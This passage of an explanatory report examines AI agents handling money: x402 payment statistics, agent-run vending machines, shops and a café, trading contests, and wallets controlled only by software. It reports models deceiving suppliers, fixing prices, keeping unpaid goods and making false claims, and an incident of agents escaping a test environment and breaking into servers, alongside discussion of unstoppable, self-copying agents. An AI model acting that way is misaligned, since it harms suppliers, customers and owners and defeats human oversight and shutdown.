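These numbers are also hard to reconcile with Visa's, so the two sources must be counting different things. The busiest month in CryptoSlate's data had 4.85 million payments. A whole year at that rate would produce 58 million, about half of Visa's total, even though Visa had already removed suspicious payments.

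### Tests, self-dealing and ordinary transfers

No reliable total exists for real purchases by AI agents, partly because faking a purchase costs almost nothing. In wash trading, someone who owns two wallets can send the same $100 back and forth 1,000 times and create $100,000 of volume without buying anything. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that people shouldn't treat x402's hundreds of millions of payments as evidence of adoption, because an interested party can manufacture them. Anyone selling a token linked to agent payments, for example, has a motive to make the system look busy.

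Artemis uses a filter to try to detect artificial payments. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, reports that the filter classed an average of 64% of x402 transactions as "gamed" between 9 November 2025 and 7 February 2026, with a peak of 90% on one day. In another article, Four Pillars says the artificial share had dropped from about 90% in the early days to between 20% and 30% roughly 250 days after launch. Both statements could be true if the share fell steeply during the winter. Artemis keeps its detailed rules secret so that cheats can't avoid them, but this also means outsiders can't check how many genuine payments the filter rejects.

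Filtering can greatly change the result. Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, a16z crypto, estimates that agents were making about $1.6 million of x402 payments a month, while Bloomberg had reported $24 million using data from the protocol's own website. a16z crypto would benefit from a larger number, so its lower estimate deserves some weight.

A different problem is that ordinary transfers can be mistaken for x402 payments. Exchanges and bridges, the services that move tokens between blockchains, use the same type of signed authorisation as x402 payments in the stablecoin USDC. Bitquery, another data firm, counted 18.3 million transfers of this type in August 2026, worth $2.59 billion. The blockchain Arbitrum had only 1.9% of the transfers but 90% of the money, or about $6,700 per transfer. Very few of those transfers can have been agents buying search results. Including them would put the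 total for machine payments in the billions of dollars. The total for Base alone is about $36 million, and some of that is probably not commerce either.

Even a real purchase through x402 might not involve an AI agent. A simple script that buys the weather forecast every morning leaves the same record as a language model that chooses to buy it. People can also use the protocol to buy memecoins. Hodge concludes that most x402 volume doesn't come from AI agents and that much of it isn't commerce.

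A more cautious method counts only payments to sellers that an analyst can identify. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) found $32,900 of these on Base in the 30 days before 12 October 2026. They came from 5,620 buyer addresses and went to 1,521 sellers, an average of under $6 per address and about $22 per seller. x402intel, a small tracker, stresses that this total is a minimum because it excludes every seller outside its catalogue. It also quotes, but hasn't verified, an outside figure of $1.24 million for the companies that process x402 payments.

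The true monthly value of agents' purchases through x402 is probably between these two numbers. The range is very wide, but even the higher number is small. Truth Terminal's creator sold 15 million Fartcoin in one deal, and their quoted value of about $22 million equals roughly 18 months of x402 payments at the higher rate.

### Budgets, not savings

People seem to be using these wallets more seriously. wallstreet-online reports that the median time from a wallet's first funding to its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Early users mostly tried x402 with wallets they already had, while newer users seem to set up wallets specifically for these payments.

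Chainalysis also measured the share of new wallets that received more money within 30 days of their first funding. That share rose from 70.6% for wallets first funded in the third quarter of 2025 to 89.3% for those first funded in the second quarter of 2026. This is decent evidence of repeat use, though it covers only wallets that made payments on at least two different days, which excludes one-off experiments.

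These figures show spending, but they are little evidence of whether agents can accumulate anything. A person who refills her agent's wallet every week is giving it a working budget. Some of the refills could in principle be earnings from customers, which the published figures don't separate out, but that money would still belong to the account holder, as would any profit from what the agent bought.

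The number of wallets isn't a count of agents either. A company with 1,000 agents would appear on the blockchain as 1,000 buyers if each agent had its own wallet, but as one buyer if they all shared a wallet.

### Merchants and platforms that refuse agents

Merchants can refuse to sell to an agent even if its owner has given it permission to spend. *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) reports that Delta, United and Amazon ban buying agents. Other merchants may block agents by accident. Many have tuned their websites to stop automated checkout, and they now have to distinguish the bots they want from the ones they don't. Even if an agent reaches the checkout, the merchant's fraud software may decline a genuine purchase because it looks unusual.

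OpenAI proposes that merchants recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for bots to sign their requests so that websites can verify where they came from. It is also working with several fraud-prevention companies. Google has a separate standard, AP2, for verifying that a user authorised a purchase. But there is not yet one widely accepted way for an agent to prove whom it represents and what it may do. a16z crypto expects merchants to keep blocking agents until there is. It invests in blockchain companies and would like blockchains to provide the solution.

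Global News reports concerns among banks that agents will overspend or buy the wrong item, and that customers will then make fraud claims. A customer's claim is weak if she approved the exact item with her fingerprint, but if she only told her agent to "keep the house stocked", it's much harder to say whether she authorised a $400 coffee order.

*Delegation Rights* describes a "delegation gap" created by platforms that forbid automated account use. The paper proposes a right for account holders to appoint software to use their accounts, with four conditions. The user must be able to withdraw permission. The agent must act as her representative and can't become a new account holder. It can do only what she could do herself. The right covers only how she uses her account and gives her no new privileges.

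The paper's case for changing the rules is partly about investment. Suppose a developer could spend $60,000 making an agent work well on an airline's website, creating a total of $100,000 in value for everyone involved. If the airline can ban the agent at any time, it can wait until the developer has spent the money and then demand half the value. That leaves the developer $50,000 to cover a cost of $60,000, so a developer who sees this coming won't start. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

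Letting users appoint any agent they like would solve this problem, but agents might overload the website or expose other passengers' data, and the developer wouldn't bear all of the harm. *Delegation Rights* therefore favours certification. An agent would have protected access if it could show the user's authorisation, keep an audit trail and respect limits on how often it contacted the site. The airline couldn't refuse such an agent merely for being automated, but could still refuse one that didn't meet these requirements.

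This seems a sensible compromise, but a lot depends on who sets the test, since a platform that wrote its own could fail every competitor's agent. The paper's simulations support certification, but they use illustrative values, so they don't show how large the benefit would be. Because the right would belong to the account holder, it could greatly increase the number of places where agents can spend without making any agent more independent of its owner.

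x402 mostly avoids the delegation gap because the buyer has no account for a platform to close. However, this helps only with sellers that have chosen to accept it. An agent can buy a search result this way, but not a ticket from an airline that bans it.

### Small payments and large totals

A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. If a company lets each of its 200 agents make purchases of up to $25 without asking, and each agent makes 40 purchases a day, the company could spend $200,000 a day without anyone having approved that total. This concerns financial supervisors as well as owners, particularly if many agents run up debts to the same supplier or make the same mistake at once.

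Small payments can add up quickly because software can buy so fast. Visa mentions agents that make thousands of transactions an hour. At 2,000 payments an hour and the 14-cent average from Visa's x402 data, one agent would spend $280 an hour, or $6,720 a day. Some of that money might pass through a chain of agents paying other agents, and Visa acknowledges in its article that there is no settled way to unwind such a chain if one payment goes wrong.

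The obvious remedy is a cap on total spending. A daily cap of $200 would stop that agent after about 43 minutes. For a company with many agents, the cap has to cover all of them together, which is harder if some pay by card and others through x402 or MPP. Each system can enforce its own limit, but the company needs a single record of all payments to know when it has reached the overall cap.

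## Experiments in which AI agents run businesses and trade

To build up money without depending on gifts or refills from its owner, an AI agent has to earn more than it costs to run. Several companies have tested whether agents can do this, first in simulations and then with real shops and trades. The best models now make a good profit in simulations, but results with real money are much weaker.

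### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, tests AI agents by having them run small businesses. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, began with a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (2025) reports that agents often got worse at running the machine over a long run, even though each task was very simple. It also notes that people could misuse an agent's ability to acquire capital.

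In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Its score is its final bank balance. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a third-party summary, the agent pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments. It can search the internet for products, negotiate with suppliers by e-mail, stock the machine, and write itself notes and reminders. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* adds that some suppliers try to cheat the agent, some deliveries arrive late or not at all, and some customers demand refunds.

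These are some of the scores that Andon Labs had published by late September 2026, averaged over five or six runs per model.

| Model | Average final balance | Spread, where given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
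| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | |

With so few runs, small gaps between models mean little. Opus 5 is ahead of Opus 4.7 by only $245, far less than the spread across either model's runs. Astra's lead of more than $4,000 over Opus 5 is more convincing. Newer models don't always earn more, since Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's balance. This doesn't show that an ordinary person would beat Astra.

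Part of the difficulty is probably memory. According to the third-party summary, an agent can see only about 69,000 tokens (short chunks of text) at a time, while a full run produces 60 to 100 million. By the end of a run, the agent can see about 0.1% of its own history and has to rely on its notes for the rest. If it orders 200 cans of cola and doesn't write this down, it may well order them again. The final balance wouldn't reveal this mistake. *AutoVend* (2026) argues more generally that final results alone show little about why agents succeed or fail.

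*AutoVend* lists several newer tests of the same kind. Merchant-Bench and StoreBench each simulate one online store, RetailBench simulates a supermarket, and E-Commerce Bench simulates up to four online stores that share a warehouse. *AutoVend* itself examines how performance changes as the operation grows.

### What a good simulated year is worth

Astra had $15,515 left after paying for stock and about $730 in daily fees. The benchmark also seems to charge agents for the text they write, at $100 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the real price as $50, so the benchmark probably overstates this cost.

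But anyone running Astra also pays $10 per million tokens for the text it reads, and the benchmark apparently doesn't charge for that. A run has up to 6,000 messages. If Astra read a full 69,000 tokens before writing each one, it would read 414 million tokens, which would cost $4,140. A 90% discount on text it has recently read could cut this a lot, but the table uses the full price as a cautious estimate.

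Finally, someone has to carry the cans to the machine. The table assumes five hours of human work a week at $20 an hour.

| Item | Amount | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Final balance, after stock, fees and output tokens | $15,515 | $15,515 |
| Starting money | −$500 | $15,015 |
| Text the model reads | −$4,140 | $10,875 |
| Human work, 260 hours | −$5,200 | $5,675 |

On these assumptions, the business would pay for its model and its human helper and leave its legal owner with over $5,000. It would break even if the helper worked about ten and a half hours a week.

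This would be a real achievement if customers behaved like the simulated ones, but they may not. The simulation includes refund demands, but nobody in it tries to trick the machine for fun, as real customers did.

### Anthropic's office shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop began as a mini-fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026). Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which began "You are the owner of a vending machine" and included a warning that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, named Claudius, could search the web, take notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging system.

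The first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, went badly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that Claudius lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. It also claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer. The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, so these failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

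The second phase used stronger models and gave Claudius software for tracking customers. The shop expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to sites in New York and London. Anthropic says weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, though The Decoder notes that Claudius still made legal errors and could be manipulated.

This is the best evidence so far that an agent can run a real business at a profit, but it has weaknesses. Anthropic's profit chart combines all the locations, so profits at one could hide losses at another. The shop also had a captive market of office workers who found it interesting.

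Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real machines at AI companies and related firms. AI agents made the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs to help with ordering and restocking. If the fee didn't cover the cost of the staff's time, Andon Labs was subsidising the profit. Anthropic would also be subsidising it if it charged the shop less than the market price for its model.

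A similar machine at the *Wall Street Journal* did much worse. Futurism reports that one agent ran the kiosk and another acted as chief executive, with $1,000 to start. The AI bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Reporters also manipulated it into giving away its stock. They were presumably trying harder to make it fail than most customers would, but an agent known to have money would attract people with stronger motives than the reporters had.

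### A shop and a café

Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, a Claude-based agent, a corporate credit card and $100,000.

Luna did much of the work of setting up the store by itself. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes an NBC News report that Luna chose the products, haggled with suppliers, and signed up for internet service, rubbish collection and a security system. It also advertised for staff and hired two people, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day. Petersson said the founders had helped with the lease and permits. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a shop with too many candles, four copies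 of a book about mushrooms and no price tags.

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months and that the founders called this unlikely. The store did not make a profit in that time. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found in September that the $100,000 was down to $60,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of the AI tokens alone.

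The real cost is probably higher. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which would leave only $2,500 of the missing $40,000 for furniture, stock, wages and tokens, before counting any sales. Andon Labs is therefore probably paying the rent, the wages or both from other funds. If it pays the rent separately, the shop has used up about $77,500, plus any wages also paid separately, although some of this money went into stock that Luna might still sell.

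If the shop needs one clerk for 40 hours a week at $20 an hour, rent and wages come to about $11,000 a month. If Luna charges twice what it pays for stock, it must then sell about $22,000 of goods a month to break even, equivalent to about 26 of the shop's $28 mugs every day. When a reporter from *IEEE Spectrum* met a clerk an hour into his shift, two customers had come in and neither had bought anything.

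In Andon Labs' other big experiment, an agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) has an encouraging headline, but it appeared soon after the opening, when people may have come mainly to see an AI café. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

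### Who stood behind the agents

Andon Labs holds the lease on Andon Market and employs its staff, so Luna's statement to Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market," is false. All the other experiments also had a company behind the agent.

| Experiment | Whose money | Who provided the premises | Who did the physical work | Who bore the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Anthropic's or Andon Labs' | Anthropic | Andon Labs, at least in part | Anthropic or Andon Labs |
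| Andon Market | Andon Labs' | Andon Labs, as tenant | Andon Labs' employees | Andon Labs |
| Stockholm café | Presumably Andon Labs' | Andon Labs, as tenant | Baristas | Presumably Andon Labs |
| Alpha Arena, a trading contest | Presumably that of Nof1, the organiser | None needed | None needed | Presumably Nof1 |

Andon Labs protects the shop's workers from Luna's mistakes, promising that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" (SFist, *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI*, 2026). This is clearly the right way to treat them, but it means the experiment doesn't show whether people would work for an agent without such a guarantee.

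Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. Petersson described businesses with zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026), while the SFGate reporter wrote that people still have to approve whatever Luna decides. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist, but also called Luna a decent manager.

The dismissal of a worker in August suggests the truth is somewhere in between. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and had to be reminded before it acted. Whoever reminded Luna had much influence over the result, much as Andy Ayrey influenced Truth Terminal's endorsement by choosing what to ask it.

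An agent can't yet replace these workers with robots. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a November 2026 test in which nine leading models controlled a simulated robot and together put five dishes in a rack in 90 attempts. Shops that agents run will therefore need to pay human workers for some time.

### Trading contests

Trading might suit AI agents better than running a shop, since it needs no shelves or clerks. The research company Nof1 tested AI trading in Alpha Arena, a contest that ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the aim was to find out whether a language model could trade systematically with minimal guidance. Six models each received $10,000 and the same instructions, then traded cryptocurrency.

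ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances.

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Someone who had backed all six models would have turned $60,000 into $42,298, a loss of about 30% in just over two weeks. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the loss for OpenAI's model slightly higher, at 63%. It also reports that Grok, Gemini and the OpenAI model were more inclined than the others to short (bet that a price will fall).

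It is tempting to conclude that Qwen was good at trading, but a fortnight is too short to tell. Suppose that a trader with no skill has a balance that typically moves by 5% a day. Random gains and losses partly cancel out, so the typical movement over 16 days is 5% × √16, or 20%. Such a trader has about a 13% chance of gaining 22% or more. Among six of them, the chance that at least one does this well is about 57%. (This treats the six as independent, which models trading in the same market wouldn't quite be.)

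Detecting skill takes much longer. If a skilled agent gains 0.2% a day on average and its balance moves by 5% a day, it needs about 2,500 days of trading before its average gain is twice the standard error. That is nearly seven years of trading every day, and its developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

Nof1 held a second contest soon afterwards, with a total stake of $320,000, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025). ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that an unreleased version of Grok won, with an average gain of 12% over two weeks and a profit in all four competitions. Four profits are better evidence of trading skill than one, but less so if the competitions ran at the same time, because a strategy that happened to suit the market in those two weeks could have succeeded in all of them.

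GPT-5.1 came second and Gemini 3 third, so the top three places went to new models from the three companies whose models had finished in the bottom three a month earlier. All three companies may have made their models much better at trading in the meantime, but luck seems at least as likely. All these models are old now, so newer ones may well do better, although it would take a far longer test to show this.

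### Larger sums and more competitors

Astra turned $500 into $15,515, about 31 times as much, but it would not necessarily get the same return on $500,000. A vending machine has a limited number of customers, and once it is full, more money doesn't help. The agent would have to open hundreds of machines or move into a different business, and tests of a single machine provide very little evidence of how well it would do either. Larger sums are easier to use in trading, but large trades move prices against the trader, as happens when someone sells a big holding of a memecoin.

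Competition is probably a bigger problem for agents trying to accumulate money. Anyone can pay for the same models, so if Astra made its owner $5,000 a year from a vending machine, other people would set up machines nearby until much less profit was left to share.

Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Andon Labs' test, shows this happening on a small scale. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) compares how the three models did alone with how they did when they ran competing machines at the same location.

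| Model | Balance alone | Balance with two rivals | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 12% |

Competition from two rivals reduced the average balance by 22%. GPT-6 Sol still won three of the four games, so an agent with a better model keeps an advantage until its rivals can use that model too. An agent with something its competitors can't rent, such as a loyal audience or a good location, might keep its profits for longer.

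### Conduct that the owner would answer for

Competitors can also protect their profits by agreeing not to undercut each other, which is usually illegal. Several models have tried this. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. The model also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate his prices.

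TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, a US competition law, and later moved towards similar schemes, but it broke 11 truces with competitors. Opus 5 also invented quotes from rival suppliers to get better prices, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs.

The three models that Andon Labs tested in September didn't collude, but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments and had written this down as its policy.

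These models may behave worse in a simulation than in a real shop, because the instructions emphasise profit and a model might treat the simulation as a game in which bluffing is allowed. But Luna has caused similar problems with real people. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records false statements by Luna about signing leases and ordering products. In the headline of *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026), SFist accused Luna of paying women less. A claim over unequal pay would be made against Andon Labs, as their employer.

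It's not clear how much money an owner would lose by insisting on honesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, which suggests that honesty does lose the owner some money. But Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers and still finished behind several other models, so dishonesty doesn't guarantee a good result.

Some of the simulated profits also wouldn't be safe to keep. If an agent kept $2,000 of goods without paying for them and refused $500 in valid refunds, its balance would be $2,500 too high. In a real business, the suppliers and customers could claim that money from the owner, who might have already spent it and might not know the agent had done anything wrong.

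## Technical analysis: wallets that only software controls

In all of these experiments, a company held the money its agent spent. Some crypto developers think an agent could manage without an intermediary if its software had the only copy of the private key to its wallet. This is technically possible, with caveats, but the agent would still depend on people for almost everything it needs to keep running.

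### Keeping a key in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, so that even the server's administrator can't read a key the program holds. Most phones have one, for example to protect the face data that unlocks them, and many server chips from Intel and AMD have one too.

An agent's key could work like this:

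1. The operator loads a wallet program into the protected part of the chip.
2. The program generates a private key there and publishes only the matching public key.
3. The chip signs a statement that says which program is running and links it to that public key. This is called remote attestation.
4. Outsiders check the signature and read the program's published code, to see whether it ever reveals the private key.
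5. When the agent wants to pay someone, the program signs the payment inside the chip, and only the signed payment leaves.

This solves the problem that ai16z's developers had, because nobody has ever seen the key. Allen and colleagues report that protected hardware slows a small language model by less than 7% and barely slows larger ones.

This protection has limits. Chipmakers designed today's server versions mainly to resist attacks by other software, and gave up some resistance to physical attacks for speed. These chips always encrypt the same data in the same way, which an attack called TEE.Fail exploits by intercepting data on its way to the memory. Outsiders therefore have to trust the data centre as well as the chip. They also have to trust the manufacturer, which could in principle help someone pass off a fake environment as genuine. A processor flaw called the ÆPIC Leak also let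 attackers extract secrets using software alone.

These weaknesses matter more as the sums grow. Few people would attack a data centre's hardware for $500, but some might for $50 million.

Attestation also doesn't show who is directing the agent. If the program follows messages from its founder or installs updates she writes, she can control the money without seeing the key. An outsider could discover this by reading the code, but many developers keep their code secret. Allen and colleagues discuss having a language model inspect secret code inside the protected hardware and publish its findings. They leave open how well this would work against code written to fool the model.

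### Fixing the spending rules in advance

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold coins and release them according to its own rules. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how accounts on the Ethereum blockchain have moved toward this design. Originally, whoever had an account's single private key could send everything in it. Newer accounts can be programs, with features such as spending limits and permissions that expire.

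Suppose a founder puts $10,000 into a smart contract that lets her agent send up to $200 a day, and only to three addresses, which belong to a server company, a model developer and a data seller. If a fraudster persuades the agent to send him $3,000, the computers that run the blockchain will reject the payment because it is too large and his address isn't on the list. A thief who stole the agent's key couldn't send himself the money either.

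A bank can offer similar limits, but the account holder can change them. Nobody can change the rules of a smart contract unless its author included a way to. The rules restrict the founder as well as the agent, so if the contract doesn't let her withdraw the $10,000, she can't get it back.

Such rigid rules can easily go wrong. If the server company raises its price to $250 a day or changes its address, the agent can't pay the company and nobody can correct the rules. The founder could avoid this by keeping the power to change the rules, but then she would control the money again.

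A smart contract also can't check on its own whether the server company has provided a server. It needs an oracle, a service that brings outside information onto the blockchain. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can show the source of the information, but not that the source is right.

The technology is still immature. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents had reached final status, though they note that developers often use drafts. Creating a basic programmable account takes about 18 times as much computation as an ordinary transfer, but each account only has to be created once, so this probably wouldn't stop anyone from setting up thousands.

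### Automation and execution autonomy

In a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), Allen and colleagues argue that people who say a wallet makes an agent autonomous are confusing several things. An agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. It has execution autonomy if it can keep running against its operator's wishes. A wallet provides neither, only automation, which means the agent can pay without a human approving each payment.

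For example, an agent might have a key in protected hardware, where the server company can't read it, and pay its own server bill every month. If the company gets a complaint and turns the machine off, the agent still stops.

A smart contract has something close to execution autonomy, because many separate computers run it and no single operator can switch it off. But all of those computers repeat every calculation, so running a large language model this way is far too expensive. The model has to run elsewhere, on machines that somebody can turn off.

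Shutting down an agent may not stop the harm it started. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that is told to increase its crypto holdings and decides to launch a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The scheme could keep taking money from new victims after someone shuts the agent down.

### Agents that nobody can stop

Allen and colleagues warn about "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down and which may have wallets and social media accounts. Someone could build one deliberately, or an ordinary agent could escape from its operator and copy itself.

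The evidence that current agents could do this is mixed. The survey cites one study in which models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. In another, models completed many of the steps needed to spread to outside computers but not all of them, and had particular trouble with identity checks. The second study tested older models, so it may understate what newer ones can do.

More recent events show that agents can at least escape. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an August 2026 essay by soniafpearson, recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the essay notes that Hugging Face would have had an obvious company to sue. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of an agent that escaped and then paid its own costs for long without an operator.

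Marino and Juels, writing in 2025, identify three new kinds of harm from giving agents cryptocurrency:

- **Autonomy:** people may be unable to stop an agent's payments or reverse them.
- **Anonymity:** investigators may be unable to connect a wallet with the agent using it, or even tell that an AI is involved.
- **Automaticity:** a smart contract that guarantees payment can attract helpers who wouldn't otherwise trust an anonymous stranger.

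Juels also co-edited the IC3 survey, so the two papers aren't independent. The 2025 paper acknowledges several objections. Blockchain records are public, which helps investigators, and exchanges and stablecoin issuers can still step in. Human criminals already cause all of these harms. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate on a much larger scale and may cause harm by mistake.

Both papers recommend spending limits. Allen and colleagues also recommend limiting how often an agent can pay, and argue that reputation scores aren't enough because an agent gets a bad score only after it has harmed someone. Marino and Juels suggest testing what agents do with crypto before releasing them, requiring human signatures on some payments, and building off-switches into smart contracts.

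Most of these safeguards would help a careful developer whose agent makes a mistake, but a developer who wants an unstoppable agent could leave them out. Allen and colleagues treat it as an open question how anyone would detect and shut down such an agent on a network where nobody has the authority to intervene. Checks by the companies an agent has to buy from are more promising, because they don't depend on its developer's cooperation.

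### The case for a separate agent economy

Advocates see independence from banks and governments as the main attraction. *The Agent Economy* argues that agents need a financial system that doesn't require identity papers and can handle payments of a tiny fraction of a cent, and that people couldn't supervise millions of agents by hand. In its proposed system, an agent would earn crypto by selling services, then buy electricity through smart meters and rent processors from owners who list them on a blockchain. The agent could maintain itself indefinitely without financial help from a human.

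The paper only proposes this and doesn't report building or testing any of it. It also lists serious unsolved problems. For example, an agent that does a physical job, such as a delivery, has no reliable way to prove to a smart contract that it did the job. Blockchains are also too slow for agents that make decisions in milliseconds.

The paper's safety advice is sensible, but it would make its agents less independent. The paper warns that an agent with money could hire people to do things its safety training stops it from doing, and suggests rules that would let it buy computing power but not human labour. It also recommends that human sponsors be liable for agents at first and that people keep emergency off switches for critical infrastructure, so the agents would still effectively have human intermediaries.

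### What the agent still needs from people

The table lists what an agent with its own key would still need from people or companies, and where they could stop it.

| What it needs | Who supplies it | Where checks, freezes or refusals apply |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud companies, or people renting out their processors | The supplier can ask for identification, refuse the agent or switch off the machine |
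| A model | An AI developer, or anyone with a copy of a freely available model | The developer can close an account, but can't recall copies that people have downloaded |
| Electricity | A utility, usually through a data centre | The utility deals with the site's owner and can cut off the supply |
| Ordinary money | An exchange | The exchange usually has to check identity and can refuse; a stablecoin issuer can freeze tokens |
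| Goods | Merchants | The merchant can refuse, and somebody has to take delivery |
| Land | A seller or landlord | The buyer or tenant has to be a legal person |
| Enforceable contracts | The other party, and a court | A court won't hear a claim from software |

Computing power is probably the easiest of these to buy with crypto, since some networks already rent out processors for it. Allen and colleagues think these networks are likely to be cheaper than large cloud companies for small jobs, such as running a model, but not necessarily for training a large one.

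For the same reason, soniafpearson considers computing power the clearest place to start requiring agents to register. The essay borrows an idea from Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University, who compares an unregistered agent to a ship that flies no country's flag. The law would presume such an agent unlawful, and any law-abiding supplier could refuse to serve it. This could work well while a few large companies own most of the computing power on the market, but it would miss agents running on privately owned machines, and suppliers in other countries might not cooperate.

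The main checkpoint for ordinary money is the exchange, partly because of 2013 guidance from the US Treasury's financial crimes agency. Under that guidance, businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency count as money transmitters, but people who merely use it don't. Two agents that pay each other directly from their own wallets don't go through that checkpoint.

A seller might accept crypto for land, but the new owner has to be a person or an organisation. When Andon Labs opened a shop for its agent Luna, the company had to sign the lease.

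The lack of enforceable contracts makes everything else on the list riskier to buy. Suppose an agent pays $3,000 in advance for a year of server time, and the supplier disappears after a month. A human customer could sue for the remaining $2,750, but the agent can't. A smart contract could release $250 a month instead, so the agent never risks more than one month's payment. But this works only if the contract has access to data on whether the server is running, and it wouldn't help with more complicated disputes, such as whether a builder did a good job.

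### Wealth that is easier to gather than to use

soniafpearson is mainly interested in "untethered" agents, those whose actions nobody can usefully trace to an accountable person or organisation. The essay asks whether making such agents hold assets that a court could seize would improve their behaviour. This would only work if they had a reason to keep their money where courts can reach it.

According to the essay, an agent that became rich in crypto, or even in a currency that agents invented, would have trouble spending some of its money. The people who sell what it most needs, such as computing power, hardware and energy, want money that they can use. An agent without access to legal institutions also can't own property, enforce a contract or safely keep its savings in a bank.

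Suppose an agent has $1 million in stablecoins but can find only $2,000 worth of servers and data to buy each month. It would spend $24,000 a year, or 2.4% of its wealth. The rest would be of little use unless the agent found something else to buy.

The argument is strongest for agents that want to build factories or buy land, and much weaker for agents that mainly want to think, because they could spend almost any sum on computing power. The essay describes a hypothetical agent that only wants to read Proust. It would still need to pay for computing power, but it might never need a bank account or a court.

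The essay predicts that most agents would choose to operate within the legal system, but it acknowledges a paradox. If an agent has to put up money before it can register, it must already have earned that money outside the system or borrowed it. At least some agents would therefore have to be capable of surviving outside the system.

An agent might also avoid the restrictions by paying someone to open an account for it, as the essay concedes. That person could then buy whatever the agent wanted. This suggests that outside wealth is worth less than ordinary money, but not worthless. If the person charged 20%, an agent with $1 million could buy $800,000 of goods.

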